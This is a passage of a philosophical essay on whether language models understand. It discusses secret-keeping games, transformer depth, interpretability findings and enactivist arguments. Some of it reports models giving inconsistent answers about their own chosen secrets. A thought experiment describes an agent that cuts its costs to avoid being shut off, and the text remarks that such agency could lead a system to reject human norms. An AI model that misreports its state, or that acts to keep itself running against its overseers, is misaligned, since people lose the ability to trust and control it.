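2. Feedback. No activity returns to an earlier layer while the model processes a token. The token that the program draws does go back to the first layer, so there is feedback, but it passes through a channel of less than 16 bits per step.

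3. Activity without input. Nothing happens between a user's messages. Once it has a prompt, though, a model can keep generating from its own output until it produces a token that ends the reply or the program stops it.

4. Lasting change from experience. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use. ChatGPT and similar products can save notes about a user, but these work by becoming part of the input to later conversations. The notes last, and the model that processes them is the same as before.

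5. Self-maintenance. A model's activity doesn't power or repair the hardware it runs on, so it has none of this.

### Keeping a secret

If the text is all that has to persist, a model should have trouble with anything it must remember but not say. The number game in which Gemini 3 (Fast) contradicted itself is one example. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues tested this kind of failure systematically in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026). In Hangman, the host thinks of a word and the player guesses its letters. The researchers had four models act as host. After four turns, they made several copies of the conversation. In one copy they asked the model for its word, and in the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted the answers so far. A model passed if it said yes to the word it had revealed and no to all the others.

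In a second task, the model played a patient with a particular illness, and a simulated medical student asked about symptoms. Each percentage comes from 50 conversations:

| Model | Hangman, public text only | Hangman, private reasoning kept | Patient, public text only | Patient, private reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 2% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 26% | 54% |
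| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 12% | 16% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 14% | 82% |

Many models write out reasoning that the user doesn't see. When the researchers deleted this reasoning after each turn, as many chat services do, the models nearly always failed. When they kept it, the models did very well at Hangman. The smaller Qwen3 model still failed as a patient, so having a place to keep a secret isn't always enough. Mozer and colleagues report a similar failure by Gemini 3 (Thinking) in a number-guessing game. Its private reasoning settled on 42, but when the user guessed 42, it answered "lower".

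Baldelli and colleagues also give a proof that an agent with access only to the public text can't both leave more than one secret possible and always answer consistently with a fixed secret. Suppose the public text shows a four-letter word ending in "zz", which could be "jazz" or "buzz". The player guesses A. The right answer is yes for "jazz" and no for "buzz", but the agent sees the same text in both cases, so it is equally likely to say yes in each and can't reliably be right in both.

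This shows that the agent can't always play consistently with whichever word someone might have chosen for it, but it could still have a fixed word. If its weights always made it play as if the word were "jazz", it would never contradict itself, and a player who didn't know about the weights would still have to guess. The low scores are therefore evidence about how these models behave, and don't follow from their having only the public text.

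The problem was still there on 26 November 2026, when Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games of Bulls and Cows in Turkish against ChatGPT Voice. The host thinks of a five-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, the host tells the player how many digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere in the number. As host, ChatGPT contradicted itself in all five games, starting between the fourth and seventh turns. It once rejected the only number that still fitted its answers. At the end of each game, it either gave a number that conflicted with most of its answers or said it had forgotten the number.

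Kocakir and Ugurdag also simulated hosts that had not chosen a secret number, using all 27,216 possible numbers. A host that gave plausible answers but ignored the earlier turns had contradicted itself by the fifth turn in 79% of games. For a host that took account of the earlier turns 95% of the time, the figure was still 12%. The best strategy is to pick, at every turn, a random number that fits all the answers so far and reply as if it were the secret. Games against this host lasted 5.92 guesses on average, the same as against a host with a real secret.

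Someone who forgets her secret number has a poor memory but may still understand the game. Henry Molaison would probably have forgotten the number too, as soon as his attention moved on. The contradictions are stronger evidence against understanding, because the earlier answers were in the text and the model failed to draw a simple inference from them. Still, five games with one voice product are weak evidence about models that keep their private reasoning.

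### Running out of layers

Even if the text contains everything a model needs, the model may not have enough layers to work out what follows from it. Suppose the text describes a series of shuffles of five cups, and the model has to predict where each cup ends up. In any layer, a token can use only what the layer below has computed for earlier tokens. If the model has computed the arrangement after the first shuffle by layer 3, it can account for the second shuffle in layer 4 at the earliest, the third in layer 5, and so on. A 24-layer model that worked in this way would run out of layers after 22 shuffles.

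Mozer and colleagues argue that the problem begins well before the last layer, because a result in a deep layer isn't available to the shallow layers that process the next words. In their example from 2025, a user told Gemini 2.5 Flash that Fred had picked up his fishing pole and driven to the bank, and asked what shoes Fred should wear. The model gave advice for a river bank. When the user then asked whether Fred would find a cash machine at this bank, the model answered that this was highly likely. Mozer and colleagues note that the model sometimes answered correctly and that newer models make the mistake much less often.

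In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) investigated errors of this kind, mainly in Gemma-2-9b-it, a fairly small Google model. They gave the model a clue such as "I am holding a fishing rod", mentioned a bank, and asked whether the bank was a geographical feature or a financial institution. Adding as many as five irrelevant sentences made the model much less accurate. By about layer 20, roughly halfway through the model, they could predict its answer from its activity.

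The researchers then stopped later words from drawing on certain sentences in a few layers at a time. Blocking the irrelevant sentences in the early layers improved the answers, and blocking the clue there made them worse. Blocking either in the upper half of the model made no difference. They conclude that the words of the question sometimes draw on "bank" before the model has determined which kind of bank is meant. The model may understand the text only partially, in that it reaches the right interpretation too late to use it.

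Some long sequences need far fewer layers than the cup example suggests. Two shuffles in a row always amount to a single shuffle, so a model can combine neighbouring shuffles into pairs, then the pairs into fours, much as the layered network did with odd and even. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that this works for any task that a device with a fixed number of states could do by taking in one symbol at a time. A transformer needs at most

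4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers for n symbols, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 64 symbols this is 29 layers, and for about 260,000 symbols it is 77, fewer than some large models have.

They prove a similar result for finding whether a network of points contains a path from one given point to another. This matters because following a chain of inferences is much like following a path. The model first computes which points are directly linked, then which are within two links of each other, then four, and so on. With this method, 32 layers are enough for a network of 128 points, although the proof also gives the model n³ blank positions to work in, where n is the number of points, which comes to over two million.

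No fixed number of layers seems to be enough for networks of every size, though this depends on a common but unproved conjecture about what circuits of limited depth can compute (*Let Me Think!*, 2025). *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) reports other researchers' findings that leading models are almost perfect on small networks and that transformers have more trouble learning the task as the networks grow.

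Mozer and colleagues object that Merrill and Sabharwal's proof shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. This is true of the proof, but Merrill and Sabharwal also trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on a version of the cup task. Doubling the number of shuffles required about 4.8 more layers. By their formula, a six-layer model can handle about 23 shuffles and a 24-layer model about 310. So training did find a shortcut, although a slightly less efficient one than the proof allows.

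### Writing the state down

A model can also get around this limit by writing out its intermediate results. Once the arrangement of the cups is in the text, it enters the next step at the first layer, and the model has its full depth available again. If the model writes down the arrangement after every shuffle, it can continue for as long as the text fits in its context window. The text holds a state that the network doesn't have to keep, as the corridor robot's position does.

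Writing out intermediate results is slower than adding layers. Tracking a thousand shuffles would take a thousand written entries, while Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs 45 layers. They also show that, if the usual conjectures are true, the task can't be done when the number of written steps grows only as fast as log n.

Mozer and colleagues call written reasoning a "cop out" for inferences that people make without noticing. They find it natural to talk oneself through a calculus problem but strange to need constant reminders of how two characters in a novel are related. This contrast is a good reason to look for better designs and suggests that transformers follow stories differently from people. But a reader who kept and used a list of the characters in a Russian novel could still understand it.

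The alternative is to build recurrence into the model. Mozer and colleagues classify such designs by where the recurrence runs and by how many tokens the model takes in at each recurrent step. Some of their examples are:

| Where the recurrence runs | Several tokens per recurrent step | One token per recurrent step | Several recurrent steps per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the layers | Looped transformer | No examples found | No examples found |
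| From token to token | Block-recurrent transformer | Mamba, DeltaNet, RWKV-7 | DeltaProduct |
| Both | Recurrent memory transformer | Feedback transformer | COCONUT |

Recurrence doesn't guarantee that a model can keep track of a changing situation. A looped transformer, for example, can still apply only a limited number of layers. Mamba passes a state from each token to the next, but it updates that state by a simple linear rule, and such models can compute no more than an ordinary transformer. Some versions of DeltaNet can compute more. COCONUT sends a whole vector back to the first layer instead of a single token, so its feedback isn't limited to a token's 16 bits.

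Mozer and colleagues also explain why ordinary transformers have been so successful without recurrence. During training, a transformer can process every position in a text in parallel, whereas a fully recurrent model must finish each state before starting the next and so takes longer to train. They suggest training a feedforward model first and adding recurrence afterwards.

### What researchers have found inside the models

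The experiments so far mostly show where models fail. Other researchers have looked inside models that succeed for anything like a grasp of the subject. In an early example, cited by Chalmers (2023) in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which each move can turn over several of the opponent's discs. They never showed it a board, but they found evidence that it represented the 64 squares internally and used this representation to predict the next move. When they altered its internal activity as though a disc had changed colour, its predictions changed to fit the altered board.

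The transformer had only eight layers, and a game can last 60 moves. If each layer had updated the board by one move, the transformer would have run out of layers after eight moves, so it must have worked out the position in some other way. It also doesn't have to carry the board from one move to the next, because it can work out the position again from the list of moves.

In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) proposes that an internal state represents something if it meets four conditions: it carries information about that thing, the system can use the information, using it makes the system's behaviour reliable in varied circumstances, and the state helps to cause that behaviour. The Othello results appear to meet all four. Yetman argues that representations drive at least some of what language models do, so the models aren't merely looking up memorised responses. He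 leaves open whether this amounts to understanding. His conditions don't require a representation to last after the system has used it.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that findings like these support attributing understanding to language models. They distinguish three kinds of understanding: having concepts, keeping track of facts about the world, and grasping principles that unify many facts. One of their examples of the first kind is a pattern of activity in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to names, descriptions and photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge, and to text about it in other languages. When researchers raised this pattern's activity to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge.

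Block's lookup table lacks this kind of shared structure, in which the same pattern plays a part in answers to many different questions. But recognising a bridge under many descriptions is only a small part of understanding bridges. Beckmann and Queloz also stress that models use these mechanisms alongside much shallower ones, so one impressive finding doesn't show that a model understands everything it can discuss.

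Two experiments at Anthropic bear more directly on persistence. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit". The researchers found activity corresponding to "rabbit" at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

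The planned word, "rabbit", was not yet in the text, but it was in the model's activity, where later steps could use it. If someone had deleted the cache at that point and rebuilt it, the word would have come back, because the first line and the weights determined it. A model hosting Hangman could in principle keep a secret word in the same way.

Later in 2025 Lindsey tested whether models use their earlier activity. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually answered that it was an accident. But if he had also inserted activity corresponding to "bread" before the word appeared, the model was more likely to answer that the word was intended. The text was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the stored activity. So a model can use its earlier states as well as its earlier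 words, at least sometimes and under artificial conditions.

### Klein's argument from format

Klein thinks that transformers don't process language as people do, however well they perform. His argument is about format, the way a system organises information. A list has a linear format because its items come in a single order. A tree or a network has a richer structure. Linguists have long held that people need something like a tree to follow grammar, and Klein argues that a transformer with a mask can support a list at most:

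1. Understanding a sentence as people do requires joining later words to earlier ones in a structure that is richer than a list.
2. In a transformer with a mask, later words can't change what the model has computed for earlier ones.
3. So such a transformer can't build the richer structure.

He compares "To fish, you need a rod", where "fish" is a verb, with "To fish, you are a giant", where it is a noun. The model must compute the same vector for "fish" in both sentences, because the words that show which is meant come later.

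The third step doesn't strictly follow, as Klein recognises. The vector for "rod" or "giant" can draw on every earlier word, so it could contain the structure of the whole sentence so far. Klein objects that each new position would then have to hold more and more, and he sees no obvious way for a transformer to do this. But each position can hold a lot of information, and the Othello model computes the state of a whole board from a list of moves. People can't go back and change what they heard either. They revise their interpretation when they reach "giant", and a transformer might compute a revised structure at the same point.

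Klein describes his paper as a draft that he isn't entirely happy with, and he restricts it to simple models. He thinks that transformers have learned to use language by very different means from ours, which is a milder claim than that they don't understand it, since they could still be able to explain what they write and draw inferences from it. His argument also doesn't depend on persistence. The mask prevents the model from revising its earlier vectors. He also discusses transformers without a mask, such as BERT, which can revise theirs even though they carry nothing more from one input to the next.

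### Recurrence and dynamics in today's models

Chalmers considers the objection that language models can't be conscious because they are feedforward and have no internal states that last over time. He replies that models have a limited kind of recurrence and memory, because their past inputs and outputs become part of their later input, that some forms of consciousness may not involve memory, and that recurrent language models already exist. Most language models were LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, before transformers replaced them.

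He doesn't think these replies dispose of the objection. He counts it among the strongest, and says it would be reasonable to put the chance that consciousness requires recurrent processing at one in three or higher. His replies are more effective when the question is about understanding. Feeding the text back in lets a model draw inferences from earlier parts of a conversation, whether or not it gives the model any experience. Recurrent language models also make the objection easier to test. If understanding required recurrence, we would expect these models to have some ability that otherwise equally capable transformers lacked, and so far the clearest candidate is keeping track of long sequences of changes.

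In *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, Ugail and Howard (2026) looked for brain-like dynamics in an ordinary transformer, GPT-2-medium, by recording its activity while it generated 256 tokens at a time. They combined two measures from neuroscience into one index. The first measures how strongly fluctuations at one time are related to those much later, and the second measures how much the synchrony between different parts of the network varies over time. In the brain, both tend to change under anaesthesia.

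The index averaged 0.41 for reasoning prompts, −0.58 for repetition prompts, and −0.19 when the researchers made token choice so random that the text became incoherent. Damaging the top four layers gave intermediate values of 0.17 and 0.19. Each average came from only 15 texts. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Ugail and Howard report a significant difference only between reasoning and the very random text. They give a t-value of 2.48 for the difference between reasoning and repetition, but their averages and standard errors imply about 7.9.

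Ugail and Howard say that the index doesn't measure consciousness and that nobody has shown it to be related to how well a model performs. They also acknowledge that the texts differed in vocabulary and predictability as well as in how much reasoning they required. In the damaged models, they recorded from layers well below the damage. Since activity only moves up through the layers, the damage could have affected the recorded layers only by changing which tokens the model produced.

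The same point applies to the undamaged model. Its activity at each token depends only on its weights and the text up to that token, so processing all 256 positions of a finished text in parallel would give the same index. The pattern that looks like activity unfolding over time therefore doesn't require the model to compute the positions one after another.

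## Enactive arguments about language models

Enactivists doubt that language models understand, mostly for reasons that have little to do with how activity unfolds inside a transformer. Barandiaran, with Lola Almendros of the University of Salamanca, makes the most detailed case in *Transforming Agency* (2024; published in a journal in 2025). They apply Barandiaran's three conditions for agency, described earlier, to ChatGPT and conclude that it isn't an autonomous agent.

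### The three conditions applied to ChatGPT

Individuality requires a system to produce or at least sustain itself, and ChatGPT relies on people for that. It is also hard to say what the individual would be, and none of the candidates sustains itself. It could be the text, which the model turns into a matrix of numbers and then into one more token. It could be the transformer, a fixed set of operations that treats every matrix the same way, or the hardware, which works just as well when it is running something else or nothing at all.

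Barandiaran and Almendros allow that a network of habits can be an individual, even without metabolism, if the habits sustain one another. The closest equivalent in a language model may be a repetition loop. Small models sometimes get stuck on a phrase because each repetition becomes part of the input and makes another repetition more likely. The loop sustains itself, but it does nothing to counter whatever might end it.

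They also say that ChatGPT's activity doesn't directly affect ChatGPT. This is true in ordinary use, when the weights are fixed, but less true of some of the training methods they describe. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and engineers then train it on the revisions, so its activity helps to determine how it changes. Still, the engineers choose the principles and run the training, which makes this a poor example of self-maintenance.

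Normativity requires norms that come from the system itself. For Barandiaran and Almendros, such norms exist only if the system would fall apart unless it acted in certain ways, which is not true of ChatGPT. Instead, engineers choose its loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. They accept that a model's output has something like a purpose. They call it "purpose-structured", because the model learned from texts that people wrote for purposes, and "purpose-bounded", because further training keeps its replies within limits that make sense to people. A model asked for a cake recipe will give the steps in an order that works, but in their view it has no concern for whether anyone ends up with a cake.

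ChatGPT comes closest to meeting the condition of interactional asymmetry, which requires a system to be the source of its interactions. Barandiaran and Almendros think it mostly fails, because it responds to prompts and has no internal state. But they allow that autoregressive generation gives it some influence over what it will respond to next. This influence grows when engineers turn a model into an agent by adding memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools such as a web browser, or other models to work with.

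This concession may be larger than it looks. The diver in the earlier example met the condition because she changed the terms of her interaction with gravity by jumping. A software agent waiting for an email can check the mailbox every minute, or it can set an alert and do something else. Setting the alert changes when and how the mailbox will affect the agent, which seems to be the same kind of thing. Barandiaran and Almendros could fairly reply that the agent doesn't do this to satisfy norms of its own, but then the agent fails this condition only because it fails the condition of normativity.

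They describe ChatGPT as an "interlocutor automaton", a machine that can converse but can't set its own norms, and as a "library-that-talks". They distinguish a machine's operations from an agent's actions, and use "task" for anything that can be done as either, such as summarising a report.

All this concerns agency. They concede a good deal about understanding. They describe someone who reads that it will rain, knows that umbrellas keep people dry, and takes one along. They think language models are quite capable of drawing inferences like this, and drawing inferences is a large part of understanding in the working sense. Concluding that ChatGPT doesn't understand would require the further premise that only autonomous agents can.

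### Internal state and unnoticed mistakes

Their claim that ChatGPT has no internal state or memory, and is therefore purely reactive, needs qualifying. At most, it is true of the function that turns a complete text into probabilities, because the running system carries state in its text and key-value cache.

They assume the cache in their own estimate of how much computation a model needs. They consider a model that reads an essay of 1,750 tokens and writes a summary of 250, and they count each of the 2,000 tokens once. Without stored results, the model would have to process 1,750 tokens to produce the first token of the summary, 1,751 to produce the second, and so on up to 1,999, for a total of about 469,000. They explain in a footnote that the model avoids this by not reprocessing the whole input.

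They invite readers to test the claim about memory by asking GPT to think of a number and keep it secret. The result now depends on the setup. When researchers had models host games of Hangman, the models usually kept the same secret word as long as the researchers didn't delete the models' private reasoning.

The other statement is that models never "realize" their mistakes unless someone prompts them to. Earlier chatbots did often write something wrong and simply continue from there. But reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 often stop partway through a solution, write that a step looks wrong and try something else, even though the user only asked for the answer. Coding agents run the programs they write, read the error messages and fix the faults. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves mention that developers now build self-evaluation into reasoning models. They could reply that training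 counts as prompting, but in that sense a child taught to check her sums would need prompting too.

For agents, the difference is considerable. Barandiaran and Almendros imagine a system that is 98% accurate at making a cake and still puts a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result, its chance of completing 50 steps is

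0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36.

If it catches nine out of ten of its mistakes, only 0.2% of steps go wrong for good, and the chance rises to

0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 0.90.

By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They could hardly do this if they never noticed their own mistakes.

Neither correction refutes the conclusion that ChatGPT isn't an autonomous agent. But Barandiaran and Almendros offer the unnoticed mistakes as evidence that the model has no norms of its own. Without that evidence, they have to rely on the claim that only a precarious system can have such norms.

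One of their comparisons also suggests that memory isn't the issue. They liken GPT to Leonard Shelby from the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. They say the notes let Leonard regain the agency he lost through amnesia. Agents built on language models use notes in much the same way. If notes are enough for Leonard but not for GPT, the difference must be something other than memory, presumably that Leonard is alive and has goals of his own.

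### Algospeak and what is at stake in talking

In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) start from language instead of agency. They think exaggerated claims about language models rest on the assumptions that a language is a complete thing a model could capture and that data can contain all of it. On the enactive view, language is something people do together, and it is never complete. Stephen Downes, who writes about education, objects that he knows of nobody who holds either assumption. He may be right, but the rest of their argument doesn't depend on anyone holding them.

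Birhane and McGann argue that language models, at least in their present form, can't be linguistic agents as humans are, because the models lack three features of human language. Human language is embodied, since people talk with their voices, faces and hands. It is participatory, since the people in a conversation shape it together. It is also precarious, since a conversation can break down and the speakers may have something to lose.

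Their main example is algospeak, language people use online to get past automatic moderation. Some people write "unalive" instead of "kill" because they expect the platform to hide posts that contain the usual word. Someone who earns a living from videos, or relies on an online support group, may have a lot to lose if a post disappears. When the platform starts detecting the new word, people have to invent another.

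The example involves two kinds of persistence. Keeping up with the changing vocabulary requires lasting change from experience, or at least access to recent text. A model might miss the meaning of a word that appeared after its training ended, but regular retraining or a web search would help. Having something to lose is closer to self-maintenance, and retraining wouldn't provide it.

But having something to lose doesn't seem necessary for understanding algospeak. A sociologist who has never posted a video can work out what "unalive" means, explain why people use it and predict which words they will replace next. Having something to lose explains why people invented algospeak. It is a better reason to conclude that models don't take part in language as people do than to conclude that they don't understand it.

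### A body, a world and an algorithm

Some objections concern the body. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan argues in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) that language models are disembodied even though they run on physical computers. Humans and other animals, by contrast, interact "in continuous time" with a lasting world, which they share with others who do the same, and each does so through a body that is in one place at a time. Shanahan says models lack the foundations of mind "as it arises in biology", which leaves open whether a mind could arise another way.

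This argument requires activity that continues over time and a world that persists, but it doesn't obviously require self-maintenance. A robot that moved around a house all day might satisfy it, even if its owner charged and repaired it. Adding a camera to a chatbot wouldn't be enough. As Barandiaran and Almendros point out, a model that analyses a photograph doesn't explore the scene, so its actions don't change what it sees.

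The biologist Johannes Jaeger goes further in *Artificial Intelligence Is Algorithmic Mimicry*, a 2023 preprint, arguing that no algorithm can be an agent. He gives three reasons. First, living things manufacture themselves and so can set their own goals, while an algorithm's goals come from people. Second, a living thing's symbolic and physical sides are inseparable, whereas engineers isolate software from hardware as far as they can. Third, living things face a large world, in which most problems are ill-defined, while an algorithm works in a small world, in which every problem is well-defined.

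Language models make the contrast between large and small worlds less convincing. Models now give sensible advice about cheering up a friend, which isn't a well-defined problem like chess. Jaeger could reply that the model only ever solves the well-defined problem of which token to produce. But a neuron's job may also be well-defined, even though the person it belongs to faces a large world.

Jaeger's point about manufacture is stronger, and it depends entirely on self-maintenance. It would rule out present language models whether or not they were recurrent, but it is less clear that it rules out every algorithm. If a program ran a factory in which robots mined the materials, made the chips and replaced one another, the factory would follow an algorithm and also manufacture itself. Jaeger might reply that the factory's goals still came from its programmers, but that would mean self-manufacture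 isn't enough to give a system goals of its own.

If engineers gave ChatGPT a recurrent network, let its weights change after every conversation and kept it active between messages, Barandiaran and Almendros would have to withdraw their statement that it has no internal state. ChatGPT would also follow algospeak more easily. But people would still power it, repair it and choose what it was trained to do, so it would still fail the conditions of individuality and normativity. Jaeger's argument about manufacture would also still apply. These last objections would remain however good a model's memory was, and they aren't specific to feedforward networks.

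Even in animals, some acts of sense-making may not require feedback during the act. *On the Spatiotemporal Extensiveness of Sense-Making* (2019), which the cognitive scientist Tom Froese co-wrote, discusses "ultrafast cognition", in which an organism responds before signals can travel back through its nervous system and correct the movement. This is awkward for enactivists who define sense-making partly by adaptivity, since adaptivity involves monitoring and correcting, which take time.

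### Competence from patterns of use

These arguments leave enactivists to explain why language models are so good at language if the models have no stake in anything. Durt, Froese and Fuchs offered an answer in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience* (2023). People use words in regular patterns, and much of what words mean depends on those patterns. A model trained on enough text can pick up these patterns and produce sentences that mean something to readers, without having or imitating the mental life of the people who wrote the text.

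Distributional semantics studies a word's meaning through the words that occur near it. Durt and his co-authors agree with this approach that statistics about text reflect meaning, but they think the statistics reflect only part of it, because written words are only part of how people use language.

Durt develops the point in a separate paper, *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, which distinguishes a remark's context, the situation and practices it belongs to, from its co-text, the words around it. Suppose a guest says "It's cold in here". The context includes the open window and the host who could close it. A language model gets only co-text, so it can take the remark as a request if the text mentions the window. Durt thinks co-text can make up for missing context remarkably well, because people's use of language has already shaped the patterns in the text. But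 he denies that a model understands meaning, since it doesn't itself place the text in the wider context of human life.

This explanation doesn't require any of the five kinds of persistence. It plausibly accounts for where a model's abilities come from, but explaining how a system acquired an ability doesn't show that it lacks the ability. Children also learn to talk by picking up patterns in how other people use words, and nobody concludes that they don't understand. Durt can reply that a child, unlike a model, is in the room with the guest and the window. How much this matters depends on the subject. It matters a great deal for noticing that a guest is cold, and very little for following the proof that √2 is irrational.

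### Froese's dilemma

Froese, who now heads a research unit at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), has since moved away from this position. He had been sceptical for some time. In a 2019 essay he and a co-author doubted that deep neural networks could solve the problem of meaning in AI, on the grounds that things mean something to living beings because their existence is precarious. In *Sense-Making Reconsidered*, written for the journal *Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences*, he argues that the success of language models forces enactivists to give something up. We can set out the problem as four claims that can't all be true:

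1. Language models have genuine linguistic competence.
2. Such competence requires sense-making.
3. Only living things are capable of sense-making.
4. Language models aren't alive.

Froese takes the first and last claims as given. That leaves what he calls the "AI dilemma": either language models make sense of things without being alive, or their kind of competence doesn't require sense-making. He chooses the first option.

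The physicists Adam Frank and Marcelo Gleiser and the philosopher Evan Thompson resist the first claim. According to Froese, their book *The Blind Spot* (2024) maintains that no AI system comes close to "realizing relevance", which means picking out what matters in a situation. Older programs were notoriously bad at this. Programmers struggled to supply all the facts a machine might need that people find too obvious to mention, such as that carrying a cup of coffee into the kitchen moves the coffee too but doesn't change the colour of the walls. Froese replies that language models have in practice overcome the problem of common-sense knowledge, so the failures of older programs are now weak evidence against AI.

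He seems right about the performance. Frank, Thompson and Gleiser could answer that realizing relevance isn't a matter of performance, because something is relevant only to a being that experiences it as mattering. Frank argued similarly in an article for Big Think shortly before the book came out. He objected to calling chatbots' errors "hallucinations", because he holds that experience is the precondition for everything else, including ideas and theories. If they give this answer, no test score can count against their view. But their objection is then about consciousness, and it no longer gives them a reason to deny that models are competent with language.

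An enactivist could then give up the second claim and accept that linguistic competence doesn't require sense-making. Froese's paper with Durt and Fuchs shows how this might work. Froese now thinks this option is dangerous for enactivists. If competence can exist without any sense-making, he argues, it becomes harder to maintain that human thinking is bound up with lived experience.

This worry seems exaggerated. A calculator multiplies without attention, yet attention may still be essential to how people multiply. Similarly, sense-making could be part of how people use language even if machines manage without it. But enactivists who give up the second claim are left with a claim only about how humans understand. If a system without sense-making can explain, draw inferences and deal with new cases, then understanding in the working sense doesn't consist even partly in sense-making.

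A better enactivist reply is that competence requires sense-making somewhere, but not necessarily in the competent system, just as a petrol engine doesn't photosynthesise but runs on energy that living things captured from sunlight millions of years ago. Barandiaran and Almendros similarly describe a model's output as having "derived" intentionality. Words on a page are about something only because people use them that way. A model's connection to the world is one step less direct because it comes from the words in its training data, and reasoning from its own earlier output adds another step.

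This makes all four claims consistent, as long as the second is about where competence ultimately comes from. But it doesn't show that the model fails to understand. Most of what anyone knows about ancient Rome also comes from other people's words, and we can understand why the republic collapsed without having been there. An enactivist would reply that a historian has learned from her own life what ambition and fear are like. Lacking such a life may limit how deeply a model can understand ambition, but it is less obvious how it would limit a model's understanding of Roman grain prices.

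Froese's solution is to give up the third claim. He proposes that language models are a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker with their own "technologically-mediated embodiment." He asks enactivists to work out which features of sense-making are universal and which belong only to organic life.

Enactivists defined sense-making in terms of a system's own continued existence, which has nothing to do with how a chatbot explains a poem, so Froese needs a different definition. If sense-making is just responding to what is relevant, models probably do it, but calling it sense-making adds little to calling them competent.

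Part of the trouble is that enactivists use "sense-making" in several ways. In *Scaling Up Sense-Making in Enactive Cognitive Science*, Kartasheva finds it applied to biological, sensorimotor, social, linguistic and existential matters, with no settled account of how these fit together. She says this makes it hard to classify the interaction between people and AI. A language model might make sense of things linguistically but not biologically. This view may differ mostly in terminology from the view that linguistic competence doesn't need sense-making, if "sense-making" there means the biological kind.

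Froese is still interested in how systems interact through time. OIST's *ECSU updates (July 2026)* (2026), a newsletter from his unit, announces a chapter by Froese and Dobromir Dotov that argues for AI built around real-time coupling with people instead of fixed input and output. Someone could think such systems would be better, or more like us, without denying that present models make sense of some things.

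### Agents that pay their own way

Today's agents are a harder test than chatbots. An agent consists of a language model and a program that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools and stores its notes. It may work on one job for hours. When the text grows too long for the context window, the agent writes a summary and continues from its notes in a fresh window.

*Embodied Cognition and the Tokenverse* (Congdon, 2025) denies that the cognition of such agents is embedded in their environment, because we can still draw a clear line between the model and its surroundings. But we can also draw a line between the corridor robot's controller and its body, and the robot's position still carried the state it needed. The agent's notes likewise give the whole agent a state that outlasts any one context window, and if the agent revises them as it learns, experience changes its later behavior. This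 isn't self-maintenance, though, because the notes help the agent do its job but don't keep it running.

Now imagine an agent that pays for its own computing. It has an account with $60 in it, earns about $10 a day by correcting other people's software, and spends $12 a day on computing. If nothing changes, the money will run out in 30 days and the provider will switch it off. The agent notices the falling balance and moves its routine work to a cheaper model, which cuts its costs to $7 a day. The balance now rises by $3 a day. Whether the agent maintains itself depends on which enactive concept we apply:

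| Concept | Does the agent satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| Autopoiesis | No. Other people make the chips, the electricity and the model's weights. |
| Operational closure | Yes. The earnings pay for the computing, and the computing makes the earnings possible. |
| Precariousness | Only partly. The work stops when the money runs out, but the notes and weights stay intact. |
| Adaptivity | Apparently. It detects a drift towards the limit and corrects it. |
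| Self-sustaining habits | Possibly, if some ways of working survive only because the agent keeps using them and recording that they worked. |

The agent does better than a thermostat because it needs money to keep running, so a falling balance is bad for it even if nobody told it to save. It also does more than the robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger, since it can find new ways to earn or save when the old ones fail.

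An enactivist's best objection is that the agent isn't precarious in the way a living cell is. It could sit in storage for a year and resume as if nothing had happened. The threat to its survival also comes largely from a rule, like the decay of a simulated cell. Electricity and worn-out chips do cost real money, but the provider could waive the bill, whereas nobody can waive a cell's need for energy. The agent is also hard to identify. If the provider replaces the model but the notes and account carry over, it isn't clear whether the same agent has survived. Barandiaran and Almendros found this difficulty with ChatGPT.

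They suggest that present models' lack of genuine agency may be a safety feature, since a system that set its own norms could reject ours. An agent that had to protect its bank balance might be a small step towards such agency, but that would leave open whether it was also a step towards understanding.

Two agents that answer questions about tax might have the same model and the same notes, but one pays for its own computing and an employer pays for the other's. As long as both stay switched on, they would give the same answers and explanations and spot the same errors in a tax return. It is very hard to believe that who pays for the computing determines whether an agent understands tax law. An enactivist can reply that neither agent understands it, because only a body that continually rebuilds itself is precarious in the right way. But on that view, it makes no difference how well an agent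 remembers, learns or looks after its resources, and the case against its understanding rests entirely on what it is made of and who made it.

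## Do these arguments assume what they set out to show?

Someone who says that understanding tax law requires a body that rebuilds itself may simply have defined understanding to require one. Suppose we define cognition as self-maintaining activity and treat understanding as a kind of cognition. Then a stateless system that answers questions doesn't understand, because it doesn't maintain itself. This follows from the definition, but it doesn't show whether the system understands in the ordinary sense, as a mechanic understands engines.

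An argument is objectionably circular when nobody would have a reason to accept one of its premises without already accepting the conclusion. Having premises that imply the conclusion isn't a fault, since this is true of every valid argument.

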